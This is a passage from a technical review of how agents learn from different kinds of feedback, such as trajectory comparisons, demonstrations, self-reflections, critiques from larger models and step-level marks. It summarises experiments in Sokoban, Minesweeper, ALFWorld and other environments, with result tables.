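The study also shows how to avoid using labels to learn how the environment works. The agent first explores without feedback and looks for pairs of trajectories that differ in ways earlier pairs did not. The teacher then labels all the pairs in one batch. The number of labels guaranteed to be enough depends on the number of features and the length of an attempt, but not on the number of states. An earlier guarantee grew with the number of states. Labelling everything at the start had worked badly for Christiano and colleagues, whose early recordings covered too few states.

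### Unlimited answers and small budgets

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes the most general argument for comparisons. It also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the teacher never makes mistakes. Each answer then rules out some combinations of weights, and the paper measures ambiguity by how many combinations remain.

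They prove that an unlimited number of comparisons leaves less ambiguity than an unlimited number of demonstrations or corrections. The proof depends on which pairs of trajectories each format covers:

- **Comparisons** cover any two trajectories, including poor ones and ones that start in different states.
- **Demonstrations** cover the best trajectory from each starting state and every alternative from the same state.
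- **Corrections** cover any two trajectories that start in the same state.

The complete set of comparisons therefore contains all the information in the other two sets. It can also show things a demonstration never does, such as which of two failed attempts is better. Proving that the ambiguity is strictly lower requires assuming that at least one of these extra comparisons reveals something new.

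The result does not show that comparisons are easier to collect or that each one is more informative. Just 100 trajectories form 4,950 pairs, and an agent that chooses among seven actions for 64 steps in a room can produce far more trajectories than anyone could compare.

The ranking of feedback types was different with small budgets. In a small grid world with two features, Larian and colleagues gave a learner between 1 and 20 randomly chosen items of each type. Demonstrations left the least ambiguity at every budget, and a single one was often nearly enough. Comparisons came close only after about 15 items. Corrections reduced ambiguity more slowly and then levelled off, because they kept providing similar information.

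This does not necessarily contradict the finding by Metz and colleagues that comparisons held up relatively well with fewer items, because the two studies use demonstrations differently. Larian and colleagues treat each demonstration as better than every alternative, so one item rules out many combinations of weights. Metz and colleagues compare each demonstration with a segment of random behaviour, which gives the reward model much less to learn from. Both studies count a demonstration as one item, however many actions the teacher performs.

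### Choosing the room as well as the question

Even unlimited feedback can leave the reward uncertain if it all comes from one environment. If a room contains no lava, for example, no comparison or demonstration in that room can show how bad it is to step into lava. Larian and colleagues prove more generally that whenever a second environment allows the agent to encounter new combinations of features, feedback from the first may fit a reward function that is wrong in the second.

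Their teaching method therefore starts by choosing environments, repeatedly adding the one that can rule out the most remaining reward functions. It then selects the most informative feedback within those environments. They tested the method on 50 grid worlds of 6×6 squares and 50 lava mazes made with the software BabyAI is built on, holding out a fifth of the layouts for testing.

With this method, agents made no serious mistakes in the new grid worlds and almost none in the new lava mazes, whichever type of feedback they learned from. Agents given the same amount of randomly chosen feedback did worse. Agents that learned from demonstrations needed feedback on the fewest layouts, an average of 4.3 grid worlds and 5.5 lava mazes, while those that learned from comparisons needed 6.3 and 7.5. Combining demonstrations with another type also worked well, but the experiment could not show much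 added benefit because single types already gave nearly perfect results.

In the lava mazes, when the questions were random, telling the agent to stop worked better than comparing trajectories. The most important thing to learn was to avoid the lava, and the teacher usually stopped the agent just before it entered. Comparisons were less helpful because two randomly chosen trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched lava.

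The method can choose such good questions only because the simulated teacher knows the correct weights and how every training environment works. A person who knew the weights could enter them directly. A system that learns from people has to choose its questions while still uncertain about the reward, as CRED does.

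## Puzzle tasks: pass-or-fail signals against written feedback

Many puzzles only show whether the player passed or failed at the end. In Sokoban, the mistake that caused a failure may have come many moves earlier, because the player can't pull a box back. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) calls positions from which the goal can't be reached "trap states", such as one with a box in a corner.

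Suppose an agent makes eight moves in a puzzle, and the third traps the box in a corner. The first two moves may have been right, and the last five make no difference, but an outcome reward of 0 counts against all eight. In *Agent Reinforcement Learning via Pivotal-Aware Self-Feedback Retry*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) warn that training on such failures penalises correct early decisions and can make an agent worse.

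Successes would correct this, but they are rare. If each move has four options and only one sequence of eight moves solves a puzzle, an agent that moves at random finds it about once in 4⁸ = 65,536 attempts. GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models on outcome rewards, compares attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing when they all fail.

Written feedback can describe what went wrong, for example that a box is stuck in a corner. In the experiments below, the learner is a language model, and a program or a language model writes the feedback instead of a person.

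### Attempt, reflect and try again

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, add a second attempt to ordinary outcome-based training:

1. The model attempts the task and receives a reward and written feedback from the environment.
2. If it failed, it writes a reflection on how to do better.
3. It attempts the same task again with the reflection in its prompt.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the first attempt, the reflection and the second attempt. The reflection earns the same reward as the second attempt, so the model learns to write reflections that lead to success.
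5. If the second attempt succeeded, the model learns to reproduce it without the reflection.

For a task x and a successful second attempt y₂, the last step minimises

loss = −log π(y₂ | x)

This is behaviour cloning, with the model's own corrected attempts as the demonstrations. After training, the model gets one attempt and no reflection.

The Sokoban puzzles were grids of 6 to 8 cells a side with one box and one target. The researchers generated 10,000 for training and 100 for testing. Every puzzle could be solved in at most eight moves, and the agent was allowed eight, so in puzzles that needed all eight, one wasted move meant failure even if the box was not stuck.

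The model saw a grid of letters, such as A for the player and B for the box, and had to work out what they meant without being told the rules. After each move, the environment added one of four fixed messages: the agent had solved the puzzle, had moved or pushed a box without solving it, had not moved, or had run out of moves. None of the messages identified a mistake or suggested a better move. They were part of the record of every attempt, so the agents trained on outcome reward alone apparently saw them too.

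The researchers trained two models on Sokoban, Frozen Lake and HotpotQA, where the model answers questions using a search tool. Agents trained on outcome reward alone made ten attempts per task. Agents that reflected made about half as many first attempts, so that both groups used roughly the same amount of computing. The table gives the average test reward, which in Sokoban is the share of puzzles solved.

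| Model and task | Outcome reward only | Second attempt without reflection | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-4B, Frozen Lake | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Olmo-3-7B, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Olmo-3-7B, Frozen Lake | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Olmo-3-7B, HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

The full method did best in every row, but its lead varied widely. Shi and colleagues suggest that HotpotQA gained least because its reward gives partial credit and the model has less to discover about how the task works. When reflecting on Sokoban and Frozen Lake, the model was prompted to write a rulebook covering the symbols, the effects of actions and useful strategies. Some of the gain may therefore come from working out the rules, and an agent that already knew them might benefit less.

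### What the second attempt contributed

In the runs without reflection, the model still made a second attempt. It received the full record of its first attempt, including the messages and the reward, and a general instruction to do better.

Trying again without a written reflection raised Qwen3-4B's success rate in Sokoban from 6% to 59%, about two-thirds of the total gain. Adding the reflection raised it by another 28 percentage points. Olmo-3-7B gained almost nothing from trying again until it also wrote reflections. For Qwen3-4B in Frozen Lake, trying again without a reflection was worse than training on outcome reward alone.

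These runs separate the effect of the reflection from that of the second attempt, but they don't isolate the effect of the environment's feedback, because no run gave the model a second attempt after telling it only that it had failed. Even without the messages, the record of the first attempt would show the board after every move, so the model could still learn what each move does.

The full method also stores successful reflections and shows them to the model when it writes new ones. Removing this memory made no difference to Qwen3-4B in Sokoban and raised Olmo-3-7B's success rate from 20% to 24%. The researchers suspect that the memory leads a weaker model to keep reusing its early misunderstandings, although the difference is small.

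### Going back to the wrong move

A complete second attempt repeats the good moves along with the bad one. PivoARL, a method developed by Guo and colleagues, instead has the model identify the earliest wrong move, write a comment on it and restart from that point. If the new attempt succeeds, only those original moves that came before the mistake share the credit. In the eight-move example, only the first two moves would get credit.

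The researchers tested this on Minesweeper, another puzzle in which one wrong move can lose the game. The table shows how often agents succeeded within three attempts.

| Training | Success within three attempts |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 48.4% |
| PivoARL without the written comment | 50.5% |
| PivoARL without separate credit for the moves before the mistake | 54.6% |
| PivoARL with a full restart | 61.5% |
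| PivoARL | 78.1% |

The extra attempts therefore helped little without the written comment. But most of the benefit came from better retries. On the first attempt, Guo and colleagues' agent succeeded 48.4% of the time, compared with 42.2% for the agent trained on outcome reward alone.

*Counterfactual Distillation* (Ge, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to Sokoban. The model identifies a poor move in its own attempt and writes a short lesson. The system resets the puzzle, replays the earlier moves and lets the model choose again with the lesson in view. It then trains the model to make the new choice without the lesson. Alternating this with GRPO raised success on a single attempt by 8 percentage points over GRPO alone given the same extended training. Both methods require returning to an earlier position, which is easy in a puzzle program but often impossible for a physical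 robot.

### Critiques from a larger model

In the experiments above, the learner wrote its own reflections, but Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, used a much larger model as the critic. Qwen3-235B reviewed the answers of Llama-3.1-8B, which then tried again. The critic received the problem and the answer but no reference solution. Its instructions were to look for mistakes, give concrete hints in under 200 words and end by calling the answer correct or incorrect.

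Critiques are available only during training, so the learner has to do better on its first attempt without them. Song and colleagues tested two ways to achieve this.

Self-distillation trains the model to give its revised answer y₁ in response to the original problem x₀, as if it had never seen the critique. The update is proportional to

[R(y₁) − b] × ∇log π(y₁ | x₀)

Here R is the reward, 1 or 0, and b is the average reward of the first attempts. If two of eight first attempts succeed, b is 0.25. A correct revision then has a weight of 0.75 and becomes more likely, while a wrong one has a weight of −0.25 and becomes less likely. If b were the average reward of the revisions, the signal would disappear whenever all eight were correct, even though the model still failed most of its first attempts. In tests on a logic puzzle and on mathematics, using the average of the first attempts worked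 better. It was also more effective than copying only the correct revisions, as Shi and colleagues do in their last step.

A critique can make an answer far more probable. A standard statistical correction weights each answer by its probability without the critique divided by its probability with the critique. On one mathematics test, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities averaged 142, which is a factor of about 10⁶². Weights of that size would make training unstable, so the researchers omitted them and accepted some bias.

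Feedback modelling trains the model to predict the critique c of an answer y:

loss = −log π(c | x, y)

The model learns to predict critiques alongside ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts. It doesn't copy a corrected answer, so it is less obvious why this should help. One reason is that every failed attempt comes with a critique to learn from, while successes are rare. The untrained model solved 3.4% of the path-finding puzzles and 0.1% of the matrix puzzles. Song and colleagues also prove, in a simplified setting, that predicting critiques changes parts of the model's internal representation that rare successes barely affect, but they don't prove that these changes increase the reward.

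### Results on three puzzles

The puzzles were Knights and Knaves, where the model works out which of five people always lie; Binary Matrix, where it finds each cell's distance to the nearest zero; and Shortest Path, where it lists the moves through a small grid with obstacles. The model writes out its whole solution at once, even in Shortest Path, so unlike a Sokoban agent it cannot react to the result of each move. Each puzzle had 19,800 training examples and 200 test examples.

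| Method | Knights and Knaves | Binary Matrix | Shortest Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 5.8% | 0.1% | 3.4% |
| GRPO, one attempt | 37.3% | 12.5% | 38.5% |
| GRPO, two attempts with critiques | 35.2% | 95.0% | 38.4% |
| Feedback Descent | 5.5% | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Self-distillation | 80.2% | 97.6% | 83.0% |
| Feedback modelling | 88.0% | 97.8% | 90.5% |

All figures are for the first attempt, without a critique. Feedback Descent, which uses written feedback to improve the prompt and leaves the model unchanged, had almost no effect here.

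GRPO with two attempts is the most informative baseline because the model received critiques and could revise its answers. On Shortest Path, the model learned to use critiques but still depended on them, solving 83.6% of the puzzles after a critique and only 38.4% on the first attempt. On Binary Matrix, a second attempt with a critique accounted for nearly all the improvement, and the two new methods added less than three percentage points.

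Song and colleagues also ran the control missing from the Sokoban study. They replaced each critique with a sentence saying only whether the model's previous answer was correct, and kept the second attempt and the self-distillation. The model did worse on Knights and Knaves and on mathematics, so the content of the critiques mattered as well as the chance to try again.

The gains were smaller in mathematics. After training on one problem collection, one-attempt GRPO scored 52.6% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, while self-distillation scored 54.8% and feedback modelling scored 56.7%.

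Training also used far more feedback than people could supply. The model made 256 first attempts per training step, or about 158,000 by step 616, when its training on Shortest Path ended. If half of them failed and a person took one minute to critique each failure, the critiques would take about 1,300 hours to write. A program can check the answers very easily, so these results do not show that critiques are worth a person's time.

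### GOLF and the 2.2-fold gain

Reviewing attempts one at a time misses what can be learned from them together. In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give the model all the failed answers to a prompt, along with their critiques, and have it write improved answers. If every original answer failed, their method, GOLF, replaces one with a successful revision so that GRPO has a success to compare with the failures. GOLF also trains the model's ability to revise answers.

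The researchers report a 2.2-fold gain in sample efficiency, measured on chat benchmarks, not puzzles. GOLF reached the final score of a method trained on pass-or-fail rewards with 2.25 times fewer training steps on AlpacaEval (80 steps), 2.3 times fewer on WildBench and 2.1 times fewer on ArenaHard. The step count leaves out the critiques and revised answers that GOLF generates at each step, so the saving in computing is smaller than the saving in steps. In programming, the gain was 1.5-fold.

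In one comparison on chat and writing benchmarks, critiques alone added little. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 39.94 with pass-or-fail rewards, 40.92 with a method that revised answers using only critiques, and 50.19 with GOLF, which uses both critiques and other failed attempts. In mathematics, removing the critiques reduced GOLF's performance by 4.9%, and removing the other failed attempts reduced it by 6.6%.

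### Does the feedback give the answer away?

Written feedback may work better than pass-or-fail signals only because it contains more of the answer. If a critic spells out the route through a grid, the learner's second attempt is close to copying a demonstration. A route of four moves, each in one of four directions, can convey up to 8 bits, compared with at most 1 bit for a pass-or-fail signal.

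| Experiment | Who wrote the feedback | Did it reveal the solution? |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, Sokoban | The environment sent fixed messages; the learner wrote the reflections | The messages did not |
| Ge and colleagues, Sokoban | The learner | No outside source supplied it |
| Song and colleagues, puzzles and mathematics | Qwen3-235B, without a reference solution | Sometimes |
| Huang and colleagues, chat | Qwen3-235B | There was no single correct answer |
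| Huang and colleagues, mathematics | A critic with access to the correct answer | It could |

A critic that can solve the problem itself can leak the answer even if it never sees the reference solution. In a Shortest Path example from Song and colleagues, the critique lists every square from the start to the destination, and the learner's next answer follows that route. In a mathematics example, the critique gives the final answer by correcting an addition. In a Knights and Knaves example, by contrast, the critic objects to a circular argument and suggests testing assumptions, and the learner then finds the right answer.

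Tests on new puzzles rule out the simplest form of the objection, that the learner just memorises the answers it was given. They do not show that critiques are better than demonstrations, because an agent can also learn a general skill from worked solutions. The correctness-only control doesn't show this either, because it removed both the leaked answers and the useful explanations.

Experiments that deliberately reveal the answer are a better test. In *LANPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a model the correct answers to mathematics problems while it practised them. Its accuracy in training rose quickly, but on new problems it did no better than when trained with GRPO. They then had the model criticise its earlier attempts without being told the answer or whether those attempts were right. This raised the average score on four mathematics tests from 42.79 to 44.27 for a smaller model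 and from 62.27 to 64.02 for a larger one.

A full solution is more useful to a learner than a final answer alone, so it makes a fairer comparison with a critique. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026) found that a critique that followed the learner's own steps led to higher accuracy than a reference solution did. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of such methods, reports an advantage of 5.27 points over the reference solution and 16.11 over GRPO. Leakage cannot explain why the critique did better, because the solution contained the whole answer. The critique probably helped more because it showed where the learner's own reasoning had gone wrong. But writing such critiques takes a capable model, and it is not yet clear that the advantage extends to other tasks.

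Although the fixed messages in Sokoban could not reveal a solution, the model could still write one into its own reflections. Shi and colleagues at first asked it to reflect after every attempt, including successful ones. The model sometimes wrote down shortcuts that worked only for the current puzzle, and it generalised less well. They therefore limited reflections to failed attempts, where the model has no working solution to copy.

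A model can also improve by learning only to explain its attempts. In *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt programming tasks and explain what had happened, then trained it on the explanations alone. This resembles feedback modelling but uses no larger critic. After 20 updates, the model solved 49.2% of a set of new tasks, up from 44.2% before training, while GRPO reached 48.0% after 40 updates. The researchers also trained the model separately on two tasks, each of which it had failed in all 64 attempts. After 40 updates, it solved one in 1.75% of attempts and the other in 3.29%.

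Written explanations can therefore help without leakage, but leakage may still account for part of the large gains that Song and colleagues found on puzzles. To measure that part, researchers would have to train the small model on the large critic's own solutions or remove every critique that states the answer, and Song and colleagues report neither comparison.

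## Household tasks in text: marking useful steps against naming the next action

A written critique can point out a mistake and suggest a better move in the same sentence, so experiments with critiques rarely show which part helped. In *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models*, Zhong, Misra and colleagues (2024) separated the two by having a GPT-4 teacher either mark which of an agent's steps were useful or name the next action. The teacher could write the same amount of text in each format.

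They ran the comparison in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and Touchdown. ScienceWorld simulates simple science experiments in text, such as testing whether a piece of foil conducts electricity. In Touchdown, the agent follows written directions through Street View photographs of Manhattan. The researchers' software turned each photograph into text by matching parts of the image with phrases such as "a red brick building".

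### How the marks improve the policy

The policy was a small language model with 770 million parameters. The researchers first trained it by behaviour cloning, using about 3,500 demonstrations in ALFWorld, and then improved it in four steps:

1. The policy attempts each training task once, and the researchers take 20-step windows from the attempts.
2. GPT-4 reads a window and answers whether the player is on the right track. If so, it lists the helpful steps by number.
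3. A second small model, the language feedback model, learns to predict whether GPT-4 would list a given step.
4. The policy makes new attempts, the feedback model marks the steps, and the policy learns to copy the marked ones.

In one window, the task is to put two candles in a drawer. The player closes an empty drawer at step 27 and puts a candle in a different drawer at step 28. GPT-4 lists step 28 but not step 27.

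For a task x, recent observations v and an action a, the feedback model f learns to predict GPT-4's mark y (yes or no) by minimising

loss = −log f(y | x, v, a)

Behaviour cloning then trains the policy again on the original demonstrations plus the steps that are more likely to be useful than not, according to the feedback model. Unmarked steps are left out, so the policy learns only from good steps, unlike in COACH, where a "bad" makes an action less likely.

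With the feedback model, GPT-4 does not have to judge every new step. The researchers used the F1 score to measure how well the model reproduced GPT-4's marks. This score is high only if the model finds most of the steps GPT-4 marked and marks few others. The model scored 93.2 out of 100 in ALFWorld, 83.7 in ScienceWorld and 43.9 in Touchdown.

For action advice, the policy acted for several steps and GPT-4 then named the next command. The researchers added these commands to the demonstrations and trained the policy on both. GPT-4 could write up to 100,000 tokens in each format. An ALFWorld command averages 4.5 tokens, so this limit allows about 22,000 named actions. Listing a useful step takes roughly as many tokens as naming an action, but every step that GPT-4 leaves out also counts as "not useful" without using any more tokens.

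### Marks helped a little and named actions did harm

The table gives the percentage of test tasks completed.

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Touchdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: GPT-4 acts alone | 3.0 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| Behaviour cloning | 62.6 | 45.8 | 57.5 |
| Plus actions named during the attempt | 56.0 | 39.0 | 58.0 |
| Plus actions named afterwards (DAgger) | 55.2 | 22.5 | 50.2 |
| Plus marked steps | 64.1 | 47.1 | 59.7 |
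| Plus one round of adaptation | 74.6 | 49.3 | 62.8 |
| Plus two rounds of adaptation | 76.5 | 50.4 | 63.5 |

Marking useful steps worked better than naming the next action in all three environments. The gap in ALFWorld was 8.1 percentage points, mostly because the actions GPT-4 named made the policy 6.6 points worse. Marking useful steps improved the policy by only 1.5 points.

The DAgger row shows whether marking steps worked better only because it made better use of the token budget. For this row, GPT-4 looked back over an attempt and named the action it would have taken at each step, for as many steps as it had judged in the other format. The results were even worse than when it named actions during the attempt, so the number of labels does not explain the difference.

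In the adaptation rounds, the policy practised in the test environments and copied the steps that the feedback model marked there, without further demonstrations or calls to GPT-4. This produced the largest gain, but the policy was tested where it had practised, and no run used named actions to adapt in the same way. The 74.6% is therefore evidence that the feedback model works in unfamiliar rooms, but it does not widen the measured gap between the two formats.

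The gains in Touchdown are puzzling because the feedback model reproduced GPT-4's marks poorly there. The researchers do not report a run that copied randomly chosen steps, which would have shown how much the marks contributed.

### Is judging an action easier than naming one?

Zhong and colleagues attribute their results to the number of available actions. Naming the next action gets harder as that number grows, because the teacher has to find the right one among all the alternatives, while judging a given action does not. An agent has about 30 plausible commands at each step in ALFWorld, 1,900 in ScienceWorld and 2 in Touchdown.

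GPT-4 judged steps better than its own performance on the tasks would suggest. The researchers checked its marks by hand in ten examples from each environment. In ALFWorld, where GPT-4 completed only 3.0% of tasks, all 22 steps it had marked as useful were useful, as were 38 of 49 in ScienceWorld and 22 of 27 in Touchdown. In another test, GPT-4 rated unfinished ALFWorld attempts from 1 to 5, and its ratings correlated at 0.61 with the true values calculated by a planning program.

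But the number of commands does not predict the harm very well. Naming actions during the attempt lowered scores by 6.6 points in ALFWorld and 6.8 in ScienceWorld, which has more than sixty times as many commands. Naming them afterwards lowered scores by 23.3 points in ScienceWorld, which fits the explanation. But it also lowered them by 7.3 points in Touchdown, which does not fit, because ruling out one of two directions is the same as naming the other.

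GPT-4 could have given mostly correct advice and still completed only 3.0% of tasks. If a task took 20 steps and allowed no mistakes, a teacher who chose correctly 84% of the time would complete only 0.84²⁰ ≈ 3% of attempts. The researchers checked the marks by hand but not the named actions, so the experiment does not show how much more accurate GPT-4 was at judging steps than at naming the next action.

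Marks could even win if GPT-4 were equally good at both jobs. Suppose it is right 90% of the time in either format, and 80% of the policy's own steps are right. If the policy copies named actions, 90% of what it copies is right. If it copies marked steps, the share is

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 97%

With marking, a wrong step gets into the training data only if the policy makes a mistake and the teacher misses it. If the teacher is right more than half the time and its errors are independent of the policy's, marking gives cleaner data than naming the next action whenever the policy gets more than half of its steps right. The behaviour-cloned policy probably got well over half of its steps right, since it already completed 62.6% of the ALFWorld tasks.

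This filtering only works if the model marks steps accurately. When the researchers replaced GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B, an open model, only 18 of the 56 ALFWorld steps it marked as useful in the hand-checked examples were useful. It tended to mark steps that opened cabinets and drawers unrelated to the task. ALFWorld success fell to 56.0%, the same as when GPT-4 named the next action.

### What a stronger teacher could change

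A teacher who marks useful steps can only select from what the policy already does. If the agent never looks in the fridge for a potato, the teacher has no such step to mark. A teacher who is always right provides clean training data in both formats, but only named actions also cover the states in which the agent goes wrong, so the case for advice gets stronger as the teacher gets better.

GPT-4 was a weak adviser in this set-up, partly because the prompt asked for the next command without any written reasoning. In *ProCeedRL*, Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested much smaller models that reason before each action. Without any ALFWorld training, Qwen3-8B completed 44% to 47% of tasks, and Qwen3-1.7B completed 11% to 13%. The two studies used different prompts, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest 3.0% is a poor guide to what a newer teacher could do.

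When reasoning, however, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 857 tokens per step, so a budget of 100,000 tokens would cover about 117 named actions instead of 22,000. A judge that reasons once about a 20-step window could produce 20 marks from that reasoning. Under a fixed token budget, a stronger adviser might therefore still do worse than the judge, even if each piece of its advice were much better.

Nobody appears to have repeated the equal-budget comparison with a newer teacher. Related experiments use a teacher that knows the solution, or give the agent a judgement and a better action together.

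### Five kinds of written feedback

Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues (2023), in *LLF-Bench*, provide a way to vary the content of written feedback while keeping the task the same. Their benchmark has eight sets of tasks, including a version of ALFWorld, in which the agent learns from language and never sees a reward. Following research on education, they distinguish comments on current performance, explanations of past behaviour and suggestions for the future. Explanations and suggestions can each be positive or negative, which gives five types:

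| Type | Example when the task is to heat a potato |
|---|---|
| Current performance | "You have not completed the task" |
| Explanation of a good action | "Taking the potato was right because you need to heat it" |
| Explanation of a bad action | "Opening the drawer was a mistake because you already have the potato" |
| Action to take | "Go to the microwave" |
| Action to avoid | "Don't put the potato down yet" |

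An experimenter can switch each type of feedback on or off. In ALFWorld, a program writes the feedback from the best solution to the task, the reward and the list of valid commands. The benchmark has 4 to 20 wordings for each type, so that an agent cannot succeed by reacting to one fixed phrase.

Naming the right command gives the agent much more information than ruling out a wrong one. If 30 commands are equally likely to be right, naming the right one gives 4.9 bits, while ruling out one wrong command gives log₂(30/29) ≈ 0.05 bits.

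Some explanations in the ALFWorld version explain very little. One template names the agent's action and labels it a mistake but gives no reason, so it carries the same information as a binary signal.

### Looking back and looking ahead

*Teaching Embodied Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Xi, He and colleagues, 2024) compares comments on the agent's last action with instructions for its next one. It uses this version of ALFWorld and three other environments: HomeGrid, a household grid world; Messenger, a game in which the agent delivers a message while avoiding enemies; and MetaWorld, a simulated robot arm.

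The agents learned from recorded attempts by expert programs, into which the researchers had introduced 10% to 20% random errors. At each step, software compared the recorded action with the expert's choice, then added a backward-looking comment ("You have gone to the wrong direction"), a forward-looking instruction ("Turn back"), both or neither. For some agents, GPT-4 had reworded each template in 70 to 200 ways.

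GPT-4 stood in for a human teacher during testing. It had access to the true state and to how the agent's actions compared with the expert's, and it chose when to comment and what to say. The table gives the average reward. Completing a task earns 1, and HomeGrid also gives 0.5 for some subgoals. The Messenger agents had to adapt to a new task after 20 examples, and all the language they received had varied wording.

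| Language during training | HomeGrid | Messenger, new task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.212 | 0.270 |
| Backward-looking | 0.246 | 0.378 |
| Forward-looking | 0.262 | 0.464 |
| Both | 0.285 | 0.608 |
| Both, with varied wording | 0.442 | Same as above |

Forward-looking instructions were more useful than backward-looking comments in both environments, whereas Zhong and colleagues found the opposite for named actions and marks. The most likely reason is that the instructions came from an expert program that knew the solution, while GPT-4 had to work out its advice. These agents also read the language as they acted, instead of simply copying the named actions during training.

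Across all four environments, the average score rose from 37.95 without language to 47.81 with both kinds of language in fixed wording, and to 57.95 with both in varied wording. Xi and colleagues give no exact ALFWorld scores, but they report that agents trained on both kinds did better there than agents trained on either kind alone.

In HomeGrid, varying the wording helped more than adding information. Agents trained on varied wording did better even when each agent received the same kind of language in the test as in training, with 0.472 compared with 0.325 for fixed wording. GPT-4's varied comments during the test may have put agents trained on fixed phrases at a disadvantage, but they don't seem to explain the whole gap.

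Much of the benefit depended on agents still getting feedback during the test. When the researchers removed all of it, agents trained with varied language did about as well as agents trained without language, and better in some environments.

A separate HomeGrid experiment shows when the feedback "that was wrong" is enough for an agent to correct itself. The researchers forced agents to make a mistake and measured how often their next action was correct.

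| Mistake | Without language | With backward-looking comments |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the opposite way | 37.6% | 46.2% |
| Picking up instead of dropping, or the reverse | 37.4% | 41.8% |
| Opening a bin the wrong way | 23.5% | 24.8% |

If the choice is between picking up an object and dropping it, telling the agent that one action was wrong also identifies the right one. A bin can be opened in three ways, so calling one wrong leaves two possibilities, and this feedback made almost no difference there. An ALFWorld agent with 30 commands usually has many more possibilities left, unless it can infer what the mistake implies.

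### Using a critique to choose or to rewrite

A language model can propose several actions and keep the one with the most favourable critique, or it can use the critique of a single action to write a better one. Choosing between actions requires only a judgement of how good each one is, while rewriting an action also uses any advice in the critique.

*Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches. In both versions, the model learned to predict in words what would follow from an action, wrote a critique based on that prediction, and trained itself to produce the chosen or rewritten action directly. The researchers tested both versions on mathematics, 20 Questions and simulated customer service, which requires both conversation and database commands.

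| Model and task | Choosing the best action | Rewriting the action |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, retail customer service | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, airline customer service | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 20 Questions | 24.2% | 26.0% |
| QwQ-32B, retail customer service | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| QwQ-32B, airline customer service | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| QwQ-32B, 20 Questions | 31.4% | 32.1% |

Rewriting did better every time, though only slightly in 20 Questions. In mathematics, where the agent takes a single action, the smaller model did slightly better by choosing. These results favour advice because choosing fails if none of the proposed actions is good, and a customer service agent can write an almost unlimited number of replies. ALFWorld gives the agent a list of valid commands, so the advantage of advice may be smaller there.

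### Step-by-step critics in ALFWorld

Recent methods for ALFWorld combine judging with a second try, and most use a language model as the judge. In *RLAnything* (2026), a model scores each step 1 or 0, much like GPT-4's marks. The judge sees the agent's reasoning and what happened after the action, and gives a 1 only if the action is appropriate and the reasoning makes sense.

ProCeedRL uses a finer scale and intervenes during the attempt. After each step, a critic sees the result, scores the step from 0 to 10 and writes a critique. If the score is 3 or lower, the system goes back one step and the agent uses the critique to choose a new action. Gao and colleagues collected half of the training attempts this way and the other half without a critic. In ALFWorld, the agent was its own critic.

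The policy might almost never choose the new actions by itself, and training on such actions at full strength can make learning unstable. The researchers therefore weight each piece of text in a rewritten step by p(1 − p), where p is its probability under the current policy. The weight is highest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5, and is about 0.01 when p is 0.01. If the attempt still fails, training ignores the rewritten steps.

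The table compares ProCeedRL with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that uses only the final success or failure. DAPO made more attempts per task so that both methods generated about the same amount of text. All agents worked without a critic during the test.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B, familiar rooms | Qwen3-1.7B, new rooms | Qwen3-8B, familiar rooms | Qwen3-8B, new rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.07% | 12.69% | 44.22% | 47.07% |
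| DAPO | 18.69% | 24.12% | 45.23% | 53.24% |
| ProCeedRL | 20.35% | 23.33% | 51.43% | 55.22% |
| Copying successful attempts made with the critic | Not tested | Not tested | 57.14% | 58.95% |

The critic clearly helped the larger model in familiar rooms. In new rooms, the larger model's gain over DAPO was two percentage points, or fewer than three of the 134 tasks, and the smaller model did slightly worse with the critic than with DAPO. For the larger model, copying the successful attempts worked better than reinforcement learning.

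The critic helped far more while it was present. With its help, the untrained Qwen3-8B completed 69.21% of the tasks in new rooms, compared with 47.07% alone. When a stronger model judged the steps and chose the replacement actions instead, the success rate was only 64.19% with a larger Qwen model and 64.55% with DeepSeek-V3. A stronger model is therefore not always a better critic, possibly because its actions fit less well with the agent's own plans.

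More intervention did not always help either. Going back helped most when the original step had a very low score, and rewriting good steps sometimes made them worse. With the extra judging, each of Qwen3-8B's attempts also took about 2.5 times as much compute.

### Finding the step that went wrong

In *R3L*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026; a different group from the one behind *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*) wait until the attempt is over. As in PivoARL, the model then diagnoses its first mistake and restarts from there. Training ignores the steps before the restart, which both attempts share, and gives successful attempts up to three times their normal weight.

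Compared with GRPO, this raised success in ALFWorld from 72.0% to 92.8% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 93.3% to 94.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 91.2% to 96.2% for Qwen3-4B. For the smallest model, either change alone produced most of the gain. It reached 89.4% without reflection and restarts, mainly because of the extra weight on successes, and 88.1% with reflection but without the extra weight.

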